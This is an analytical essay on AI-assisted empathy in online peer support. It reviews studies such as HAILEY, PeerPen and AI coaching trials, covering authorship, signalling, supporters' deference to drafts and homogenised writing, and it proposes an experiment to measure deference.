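In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, setting aside whether AI can really empathise. They point out that AI doesn't tire, and that people often disclose more to a machine because they are less afraid of being judged. They also think AI is less likely than humans to show in-group bias, although their evidence is their own informal testing of ChatGPT. They argue that human welfare could improve if more people feel heard as a result.

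This defence requires transparency. Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without transparency, and say that a technology shouldn't depend on people's naivety to work. Their defence therefore wouldn't cover a volunteer who sends AI drafts without disclosing it. They also concede that recipients may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, which is close to Perry's second argument.

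The two camps have since moved closer together. Inzlicht and Perry both co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review that weighs the advantage of AI's wording against the penalty for being labeled as AI. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether feeling heard is the point of empathy or only one of its effects.

What makes a supportive reply genuine may depend on what the seeker wants. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests asking which abilities a given use requires and argues against looking for one "true" empathy. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues similarly describe people in therapy as wanting practical tools, human connection or both. A student who wants a revision plan may not care who wrote it, but one who posts because nobody has spoken to her all day probably cares who replies.

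*Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* goes further and proposes a definition that doesn't centre on the empathiser's own bodily emotion, partly because people already report feeling cared for by AI. But a new definition won't satisfy someone who wants another person to care. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports an experiment by Perry's team in which 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. They hoped for someone who could properly understand them and share some of their feelings. The other 60% preferred the chatbot, so neither preference holds for everyone who needs support.

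### Empathy as a signal of what comes next

Effort could matter to people because it helps them predict how someone will behave later. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) is based on this idea and proposes that genuine human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. If a friend stays on the phone until two in the morning, you learn something about whether she will help when you lose your job. Empathy is less useful for such predictions when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced.

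In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) calls empathic replies "costly signals" and applies the argument to replies that AI has only edited. Her experiments varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported, though her conference abstract doesn't give the size of these effects.

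A simple calculation from *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* helps to explain how a signal weakens. Participants read a message from John and rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate that way (W) and how likely a cold person would be (C). The message's value as evidence of warmth is:

signal validity = W ÷ (W + C)

A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't help anyone tell warm people from cold ones. Suppose readers think a warm person would be quite likely to write a kind reply (8) and a cold person would be unlikely to (2), which gives a score of 0.80. If a cold person could get the same reply by pressing a button, C, the rating for a cold person, might rise to 6, and the score would fall to 0.57. The reply would then be weak evidence that its sender is warm, but it wouldn't be evidence that the sender is cold.

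The results fitted this pattern. In the first study, with 119 people, an AI label made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and a message blaming the reader weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, as predicted, the label made John seem less warm only when his message was kind. If people simply disliked AI users, the label should have made him seem less warm whatever he wrote. The groups in the first study had only about 30 people each, and everyone was imagining John.

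In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found that people judged those who used AI more harshly for personal tasks, such as apologies and wedding vows, than for tasks like writing computer code. They saw people who used it for personal messages as less caring, less authentic and lazier. The six studies had nearly 4,000 participants in the UK, according to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, suggest that help from other people online could cause a similar problem, because close relationships call for sincere effort from the partners themselves.

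The signal account fits friends better than it fits Koko. Koko matches strangers, so a seeker has little future commitment to predict, and a low-effort reply should do little harm. Yet the label experiments found lower ratings even for replies that supposedly came from a stranger. People may carry over a habit from their friendships without considering whether it suits the situation, much as Nass and Moon thought people did with computers. Or seekers may use a reply to judge the community, such as whether anyone there will answer the next time they post. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The limited label effects that Festor and colleagues found also fit the account poorly, though their study used advice to somebody else.

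Even if the account is right, it explains when a reply is good evidence of care, not when a supporter cares. The supporter who rejected four drafts cared a good deal, but her reply is poor evidence of it. Someone else might spend an hour on a reply mainly to collect upvotes.

### When a person who cares sends the words

Several of the objections to AI empathy are much weaker when a caring volunteer is involved. Montemayor and colleagues' objection that nobody is attending to the person in need doesn't apply if the volunteer has read the post and judged the draft against it. Perry's objection that nobody shares the seeker's pain doesn't apply either if the volunteer shares it.

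The volunteer still has to check that the draft doesn't claim more than she feels or has lived through. "My heart aches for you" may be an exaggeration, and "that happened to me too" may be false. Models rarely drafted such disclosures in the studies of the template, but she has to correct or remove any that are untrue.

Landes and Everett argue in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It* that a chatbot's empathy is fake but that empathy a person develops with AI's help is real. They compare it to five dollars in your pocket, which are worth the same whether you earned, found or stole them. If a draft helps a volunteer notice that a seeker is ashamed rather than angry, and she feels for the seeker as a result, the feeling is hers. The comparison doesn't extend to experiences, because a supporter who borrows a story about last winter still hasn't lived through it. Landes and Everett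 also worry that training with AI could encourage people to focus on saying the right things.

The objection about effort holds up best, because drafts make replying easier for the human as well. How serious it is depends on which effort the volunteer saves. Kim and colleagues distinguish the struggle to find words, which keeps some people from replying at all, from the work of attending to the seeker and deciding what to tell them. The seeker may lose nothing if a draft only helps the volunteer find words, but if it also replaces the attending and deciding, the reply would lose much of what makes it a response to that person.

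*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop seeking empathy from each other and stop giving it, because chatbots offer unlimited compassion without imposing on anyone. A drafting tool could have the opposite effect if it persuades shy people to answer strangers. But Inzlicht and colleagues mention a risk that also applies to drafts, which is that people might outsource the hard work of expressing concern and become worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may become worse at finding their way.

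Even a sincere volunteer shouldn't let the person seeking support believe something false about how she wrote the reply. How much she needs to disclose is debatable, but few people would expect a volunteer who isn't fluent in the language to mention every grammar correction.

### Authors and proofreaders

Kim and colleagues used PeerPen, the test site with both a "Generate" and an "Improve" button, to ask supporters which kind of help left a reply feeling like their own. They recruited 15 people in the United States, partly through Reddit communities whose moderators gave permission. In a video call of about an hour, each participant answered four or five real posts from mental health forums while thinking aloud. They had to try both buttons in the first few tasks and could then use whichever they liked. Participants rated every reply they posted from 1 to 5 and then gave an interview.

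| Average rating | AI drafts (17 replies) | AI revisions (54 replies) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy to read | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Shows empathy | 4.59 | 4.63 |
| Builds connection | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Offers practical guidance | 3.82 | 4.24 |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 4.82 | 4.74 |
| Keeps the content of my original reply | – | 4.33 |
| Keeps the style of my original reply | – | 4.22 |

Participants rated both kinds of reply highly, but they didn't rate any replies they had written without AI, so the scores can't show that PeerPen improved their writing. The two columns also overlap, because a participant could generate a draft and then press "Improve". Only practical guidance shows a noticeable gap, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.0 even if we treat all 71 ratings as independent, though they came from 15 people.

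The interviews showed a difference that did not appear in the scores. Participants who wrote first and then asked for suggestions tended to say they were working with the AI. One called it "about a 50-50 effort" and felt surest that the reply was hers when she had written her own version first. Another liked that she could accept a suggestion in one place and add her own words in another. When the AI wrote first, several participants felt more like proofreaders than authors. Two said they had been cleaning up its text, and one of them wished he had written something for the AI to tidy instead.

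Kim and colleagues conclude that a sense of authorship depends on who supplies the intention behind a reply and who makes the final decisions, as well as on how much text the AI contributes. This fits the case of the non-fluent speaker, who may feel like the author of a message even after a model has changed nearly every word. But the study can't separate the effect of who writes first from the effect of how much the AI writes, because an AI that writes first usually writes more. Researchers could separate them by giving some people two AI-written sentences to extend and asking others to write two sentences for the AI to extend.

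*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) tested AI help with writing replies that challenge hateful or harmful posts. It compared people who wrote alone with people who had one of three kinds of AI help. AI help made writers think their messages were more effective but less authentic. However, only those who co-wrote with the AI without guidance felt that their messages reflected their genuine thoughts significantly less than people who wrote alone did. AI may therefore change how a message sounds to its writer more easily than it changes whether the writer means it. The result may not apply to peer support, because challenging a hateful post has a different aim from comforting a stranger.

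PeerPen's users also had mixed views about effort. A participant who mainly read other people's posts said the tool gave her more energy to respond and would make her more comfortable doing so. She also feared that it would detach supporters from seekers, because supporters would no longer have to think about how seekers wanted to be treated. She would use it to answer an anonymous user but not someone she knew, as we would expect from the signal account. Another participant said using it felt like "cheating the system, not really helping someone". She and one other participant said they would normally draw on their own experiences to relate to a poster, which the tool couldn't do for them.

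Five participants were uncomfortable using AI to answer emotionally heavy or suicidal posts, and several said they wouldn't do so however good the AI was. A forum moderator thought that a person in crisis might feel worse after learning that AI was involved than if nobody had replied. These warnings are serious, but the participants were imagining how seekers would feel. The meta-analysis of human and machine partners found that people who imagined an encounter with a machine rated it much more harshly than people who had one, which is a reason for caution about the participants' predictions.

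The sample limits the findings. Eight of the 15 participants were mainly observers, so they could explain what stops people from replying but had little experience of supporting anyone. Several communities refused to take part, and some people declined because they objected to AI in mental health support. The participants were therefore probably more open to the tool than forum members in general, which makes their discomfort more striking. They used the tool for only an hour, so they could not know whether they would still feel like authors after a hundred replies, or still bother to write something themselves first.

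### Authorship spillover

Participants also worried that if AI help became common on a forum, seekers would start to doubt even replies that people had written without it. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". One participant imagined seekers wondering whether supporters had read their posts, and whether they were talking to a person or a bot.

The signal validity formula shows why this could happen even if every volunteer behaved well. C is the chance that someone who doesn't care would send a given reply, and it rises once that person can produce the reply with a button. If readers can't tell who pressed the button, the rise also affects how they see replies written without it. A volunteer who spends 20 minutes finding the right words without the button then gets less credit for them, and the seeker gets less comfort.

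Nobody has yet observed this spillover on a support forum. The suspicion studies make it plausible but can't establish that the suspicion came first, and most people still don't seem to suspect AI in a personal message. Researchers could test for spillover by showing seekers the same human-written replies and telling a random half that the forum offers an AI drafting tool. If that half found the replies less caring, the tool's availability alone would explain the difference.

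Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms record whether a reply is AI-generated, AI-revised or only lightly assisted, and let each community decide what to display. Seekers could also choose whether to receive AI-assisted replies, and moderators could turn off full AI drafts for high-risk posts. Finer labels would be fairer to supporters who accept one suggested phrase and to non-fluent speakers. But they would protect unassisted replies from suspicion only if readers believed that a missing label meant no AI. A platform can record how supporters use its built-in AI tools, but not whether a volunteer has pasted in a reply from ChatGPT.

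## Whether supporters learn from drafts or defer to them

Logs from a drafting tool show how often supporters accept a draft, but not what they would have written without one. Koko's volunteers accepted about half of the drafts Koko offered them. Some may have compared the draft with the post and found it good, while others may have sent it because it was there, and a log would record both as acceptances.

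### Five different outcomes

People who worry about supporters "relying" on AI may have any of several outcomes in mind, and each requires different evidence:

| Outcome | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The supporter puts some of the tool's wording or ideas into a reply | Records of accepted, edited and discarded suggestions |
| Deference | The supporter sends what the tool proposes in place of their own judgement | Supporters accept poor suggestions nearly as often as good ones |
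| Loss of skill | The supporter writes worse alone than before | Unaided replies get worse, compared with those of supporters who never had the tool |
| Convergence | Different supporters' replies become more alike | Replies to the same post become more similar or more often fit one template |
| Transfer | The supporter writes better alone than before | Unaided replies improve more than those of supporters who never had the tool |

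Several of these can happen to the same person. A supporter might send every draft unchanged and still learn from reading them, while another might rewrite every draft and be no better at writing alone a year later.

Heavy use of AI suggestions isn't necessarily deference. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with about 18% for the strongest two-fifths. The weaker agents may have been deferring, but they also had more to gain from a good suggestion, so following the AI more often may have been good judgement.

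### How the HAILEY trial worked

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, tested HAILEY with TalkLife users. HAILEY displays the question "Would you like some help with your response?" above the box where a supporter types. Suppose a seeker writes that their job gets more stressful every day, and the supporter has typed "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the supporter clicks the question, HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end.

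The supporter can accept either change with a click, edit the result, ask for other suggestions or keep typing. HAILEY also makes suggestions when the box is empty, and these are much closer to an AI draft than to a revision.

The researchers recruited 300 TalkLife users in 2021 and randomly gave 139 of them HAILEY, while the other 161 wrote without help. Everyone first read a short empathy training with definitions and sample replies. Each person then answered ten existing TalkLife posts on a separate site that looked like TalkLife. The researchers had filtered out posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Participants knew that their replies would not be sent to the seekers, and none were.

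### The empathy score

An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 to 6, with up to two points each for reacting with emotion ("I feel sorry for you"), showing understanding of the seeker's experience ("This must be terrifying") and exploring that experience ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77, about 20% higher than the 1.48 average for those written without it. The difference is only 0.29 points out of 6 (d = 0.24), and both averages are low.

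Fifty other TalkLife users also compared pairs of replies to the same post. They found the reply written with HAILEY more empathic 46.9% of the time and the unaided reply more empathic 37.4% of the time, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, they chose the reply written with HAILEY about 56% of the time.

The significance tests treat all 3,000 replies as independent, although each person wrote ten. This makes the results look more precise than they are. Still, the difference in scores would remain significant unless the correlation between replies by the same person was above about 0.75, which is unlikely.

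A bigger problem is that the researchers used the same classifier to train HAILEY. Its suggestions come from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained by reinforcement learning to edit replies. The training rewarded edits that raised the empathy score, as well as qualities such as fluency and relevance to the post. We should therefore expect people who accept HAILEY's suggestions to score higher, whether their replies are more empathic or just contain more of the phrases that the classifier recognises.

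In the preprint of the same title, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) report two comparisons that help separate these possibilities. One used replies that the model wrote by itself. The other used replies by 30 more supporters who got no suggested wording but could see their empathy scores and revise their replies to raise them.

| Replies | Average empathy score | Preferred as more empathic |
|---|---:|---:|
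| Existing TalkLife replies to the same posts | 1.11 | 18.4% |
| Supporters alone | 1.48 | 37.4% |
| Supporters with HAILEY | 1.77 | 46.9% |
| The model alone | 2.10 | 48.2% |
| Supporters who could see their scores | 2.24 | 37.9% |

The preference figures come from different sets of comparisons, so small differences between them mean little. Supporters who could see their scores scored about 50% higher than those working alone, yet readers liked their replies hardly any better. Thirty people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is what we would expect if they had learned to raise their classifier scores instead of pleasing readers. The model's own replies also scored well above those written with HAILEY, but readers didn't clearly prefer them. Readers' preferences are therefore better evidence than the scores that HAILEY helped, and they suggest a modest benefit.

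Supporters working alone in the study wrote replies that scored 0.37 points higher than the existing TalkLife replies, a larger gain than HAILEY added. The short training may explain this, or the study may have attracted people who cared more about writing supportive replies. Everyone in the study received the training, so we can't tell which. If it was the training, a page of advice could raise supporters' scores as much as the AI did.

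### Who gained most

The gain was larger for the 91 participants who said that writing the replies was challenging or stressful. Their average score was 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it, an increase of about 39%. Participants who did not find it challenging averaged 1.79 and 1.60, an increase of about 12%, so the two groups scored nearly the same with HAILEY.

However, the researchers asked about difficulty at the end of the study, when HAILEY could already have affected the answers. If it made writing easier, the people who still found writing hard with HAILEY may have differed from those who found it hard without HAILEY. Experience is a better way to divide the participants, because they reported it at the start. HAILEY raised scores by 34% among the 95 people with no experience of online peer support and by 13% among the rest, which makes it more plausible that HAILEY helps beginners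 most.

### What supporters did with the suggestions

Sharma and colleagues were able to classify the habits of 116 of the 139 people who had HAILEY:

| Habit | People | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never asked for suggestions | 26 | 22% |
| Asked once | 7 | 6% |
| Asked often and inserted the suggested text | 42 | 36% |
| Asked often and reworded the suggestions | 12 | 10% |
| Asked often but did not use the suggestions | 11 | 9% |
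| Asked every time but did not always use them | 15 | 13% |
| Asked every time and always used them | 3 | 3% |

The researchers conclude that participants did not rely excessively on HAILEY, since only three people asked for and used its suggestions every time. But someone can rely on a tool too much without using it every time, and the largest group often asked for suggestions and inserted the suggested words with a click. The "reworded" group may also have stayed close to the suggestions, because the researchers counted a change as rewording only if it meant nearly the same thing as the suggestion. The instructions "strongly recommended" that participants always check the suggestions, so supporters on a real forum might use them less.

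None of these counts measures deference, because they don't separate good suggestions from bad ones. HAILEY did produce some bad ones, and one participant complained that its feedback "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". Someone who has never had a stressful job should reject a line like "I know how difficult things can be at work." The researchers could have tested for deference by checking how often people accepted such lines when they were false, but they don't report doing so.

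The 26 people who never asked HAILEY for help had the lowest empathy scores, averaging 1.13. The researchers suggest that these people could have benefited from asking. But supporters without access to HAILEY averaged 1.48, so not having suggestions can't fully explain the low scores. The people who never asked were probably less skilled or less interested to begin with.

Empathy scores also fell between the first five replies and the last five, by 26% among supporters working alone and by 5% among those with HAILEY. Suggestions may therefore help tired volunteers. The smaller drop isn't evidence of learning, though, because a model's suggestions don't get worse when the supporter is tired.

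The study ended with a survey after participants' tenth reply. Nobody who had used HAILEY went on to write replies without it, so the trial can't show whether they carried over any skill or lost some. About 70% said they felt more confident about writing supportive replies, and one had realised that they tended to give suggestions before showing empathy. Each time a supporter clicked for help, HAILEY received the reply as written so far. If the researchers kept those versions, they could still check whether supporters' own wording improved between the first post and the tenth.

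### Whether practice with feedback transfers

Training experiments have tested how people write once the help stops. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors chat by text with three AI-simulated patients. The first chat measured their starting skill. In the second, which lasted 20 minutes, a randomly chosen group could get AI feedback on each message after sending it. The feedback identified strengths, explained what to improve and offered an alternative reply. Nobody received feedback in the third chat.

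The share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among people who had only practised and rose by 5.4 points among those who also had feedback. The last patient was less emotionally open, which may have lowered both figures. This doesn't explain the 15-point difference between the groups (d = 0.72), because both met the same patients in the same order. People with feedback also improved at asking questions and reflecting back what patients had told them, but not significantly more than those who had only practised.

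Louie and colleagues point out that the simulated patients resisted advice, so participants learned to give less of it, but the patients did not respond differently to empathy. Participants therefore had no sign that empathy was worth the effort, which may explain why they became less empathic with practice. Supporters on Koko get little more guidance, since they can't talk with the seeker and see how their words are received.

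The people who only practised also became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, even though their empathy had declined. This is a reason not to treat HAILEY users' confidence as a sign of learning.

As with HAILEY, the measure was not fully independent of the tool, because the feedback model and the classifier that scored the chats were trained on the same collection of annotated conversations. The study also lasted only 75 minutes, so it can't show whether the difference persists or helps real people.

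Kumar and colleagues tested coaching in a much larger trial, in which 968 people each had three four-minute conversations comforting an AI. Between conversations, one group received personal feedback from an AI coach, another watched two videos of under a minute each by a communication expert, a third got both and a fourth got neither. Everyone wrote their messages without help.

| Training | Average gain in overall empathy score | People who reliably improved |
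|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 standard deviations | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 standard deviations | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 standard deviations | 26.3% |

A person "reliably improved" if their gain was too large for measurement error to explain. The average gains are large, but most people did not reliably improve. The videos are also surprisingly effective for being only a minute and a half long.

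GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring, using the same principles, so the scores may exaggerate the benefit. To check them, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. The larger the difference in score, the more often people preferred the higher-scoring one. The researchers estimate that an outside reader would prefer a typical reply written after coaching about two-thirds of the time. But their regression predicts a 51% preference for a one-point difference and 65% for a five-point difference, so the coach's average gain of 2.9 points implies something closer to 58%. This is still a real improvement, and it appeared in writing that people did alone.

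### Whether drafts can teach

Both of these trials used feedback, so they don't show that drafts teach anything. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) offers more relevant evidence from an experiment on cover letters. People who practised with an AI writing tool improved more than people who practised without it, although forecasters had expected them to learn less. Those who only saw an example revised by AI learned as much as those who used the tool. A draft also gives supporters an example, one that fits the post they are answering, but it can only help those who read it.

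*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) also provides longer-term evidence, from 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. When software faults made it unavailable, they still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that some of the improvement came from learning.

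Those agents may have learned facts they could use in the next call, such as how to fix a common fault, but comforting a stranger depends less on such facts. The quality of the most skilled agents' work also fell slightly, perhaps because the suggestions were worse than what they would have written. Experienced supporters could have the same problem.

### Evidence of dependence

A trial in Turkish schools had a more worrying result. The Transmitter's *Many students want to learn to use artificial intelligence responsibly* reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did 17% worse than a control group when later tested without it. Another group, who practised with an AI tutor, did much better during practice, but their advantage disappeared in the test.

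The students with ChatGPT could do worse than the control group without having lost a skill. The control group probably learned by working things out, and the students with ChatGPT missed some of that learning. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a paper on how students use AI for professional messages, describes how people learn when they write without AI. They check whether a message makes its point and has the right tone. If it doesn't, they look for an example or another way to fix it, and learn something new. Someone who starts with a finished message may never notice a problem that would have led them to look for a fix and learn from it.

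How much supporters lose this way depends on how much they would have learned on their own. TalkLife supporters did not become more empathic with experience, and in Louie and colleagues' study, practice without feedback seemed to make people less empathic. A drafting tool may therefore displace little learning. Supporters who already write well could still lose skill if they stop practising, but that would take longer to appear than any of these experiments lasted.

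### Evidence of convergence

AI suggestions can also pull writers towards one style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, such as an essay on a favourite festival. A randomly chosen group saw GPT-4o suggestions as they typed and could accept them with a keypress.

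The researchers measured how similar essays on the same topic were, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays also became more alike within each country, and Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse.

Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those who used AI wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which is true but could describe almost any festival. A supporter using an AI draft could similarly leave out specific details, such as what helped them get through a bad winter, and send a reply that would fit almost any post.

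Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, yet the AI wrote about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. A platform that reported only a low acceptance rate could therefore overstate how much its supporters were writing themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test how people wrote after the suggestions stopped. The texts in their experiment converged, but the writers may have gone straight back to their own styles afterward.

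Coaching seems to cause much less convergence. Kumar and colleagues found that people used a complete phrase recommended by the coach in only 1.3% of their next conversations, although 26% of those conversations contained at least three consecutive words from one, such as "it sounds like". They also measured novelty, with a message identical to somebody else's scoring 0. People who had only the AI coach did not differ significantly from the control group. Those who had both the coach and the videos scored 0.024 lower in the last conversation, which is small compared with the gap of more than 0.2 between the AI models and typical human conversations.

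The researchers also looked for the template that AI-written replies tend to follow. Its main form appeared in 13.0% of the coached group's first conversations and 12.6% of their last, so coaching did not seem to spread it. This is weak evidence about drafts, because the coach was in effect teaching people to avoid the template. About a quarter of the coach's comments discouraged giving advice, which the template relies on, and a fifth encouraged people to draw the other person out, often with the kind of question the template leaves out. A drafting tool that writes in the template would in effect teach supporters to use it.

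### Drafts compared with feedback

The alternative replies in Louie and colleagues' feedback are much like AI drafts, except that supporters see them too late to send them. The same text could serve as a draft if shown before the supporter replies, or as a lesson if shown afterwards. Louie and colleagues argue that showing it afterwards makes learners struggle productively with their own reply first. They cite earlier research in which suggestions during a task distracted learners, encouraged them to rely too much on the tool, and sometimes left them worse off once it was gone.

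Showing the text afterwards leaves the seeker who is waiting now with the supporter's unimproved reply. Feedback can also be discouraging. One participant in the study, who received suggestions for improvement on six of seven messages, felt that nothing would ever be right for the AI and worried about turning into an "off the shelf counselor". A volunteer who feels this way can stop answering posts.

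HAILEY's results suggest that beginners have the most to gain from drafts. In *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025), an interview study of peer supporters in Singapore, participants also thought features such as editable suggested replies could help those who were "just starting out". But beginners are probably also the least able to recognise a bad draft. If people conform to a computer that shares their rating, as the teammate experiment suggests, beginners may have little basis for resisting the pressure to conform.

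Tools can also help without supplying the wording. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a paper on AI help with gratitude writing, distinguishes writing text together with an AI from getting ideas that the writer must select and express. In peer support, an idea-based tool might highlight that the seeker mentioned not sleeping and leave the supporter to decide what to ask. This could help supporters who don't know where to start, while still requiring them to think about the seeker. Some PeerPen users feared that supporters would stop doing that.

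The existing trials can't show which kind of tool is best, because Sharma and colleagues measured replies written with AI help, while the training experiments measured messages written without it. A fair comparison would give different supporters different tools and measure what they write both with and without AI help.

### A test of deference

Suppose a forum randomly assigns 600 supporters to three equal groups for eight weeks. One group has no AI, one receives AI drafts and one receives feedback after sending each reply. Before and after the eight weeks, every supporter answers ten archived posts without help. Coders who don't know each supporter's group then count how many of these replies fit the AI template, a pattern that AI models usually follow and popular Reddit comments rarely do.

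The numbers in this table are invented to show how the test would work:

| Group | Fit before | Fit after | Change | Change compared with no AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 10% | 11% | +1 point | – |
| AI drafts | 10% | 25% | +15 points | +14 points |
| Feedback after sending | 10% | 14% | +4 points | +3 points |

The last column is the important one:

effect of the tool = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without AI)

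Subtracting the change in the group without AI removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's replies, such as a new trend on the forum. Each group would write 2,000 replies before and 2,000 after. If replies by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 14-point effect would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the 3-point effect of feedback would be too small to distinguish from zero.

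A result like this would show that people who used drafts had absorbed the template and now used it unaided. To test whether this helped seekers, readers would rate the unaided replies without knowing who wrote them. If the ratings also rose, supporters would have learned a stock pattern that works, which is both transfer and convergence. If the ratings stayed the same, supporters would have learned the pattern without writing better replies. If the ratings fell compared with the group without AI, the tool would have weakened supporters' skills or kept them from learning.

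However, the template count can miss the most extreme deference. A supporter who sends every draft without reading it cannot absorb the template, so her unaided replies may look unchanged after eight weeks. Researchers would also need to see how she treats bad drafts.

A separate session with the tool switched on could test whether supporters judge the drafts or defer to them. One draft in five would be unsuitable, with some answering a different post and others claiming an experience that the supporter has said she never had. Supporters who accepted 60% of the good drafts and 10% of the bad ones would be using their judgement, while those who accepted 60% and 50% would mostly be deferring. A log of accepted drafts would look much the same in both cases. The session should use archived posts, as the HAILEY trial did, so that no seeker receives a bad reply.
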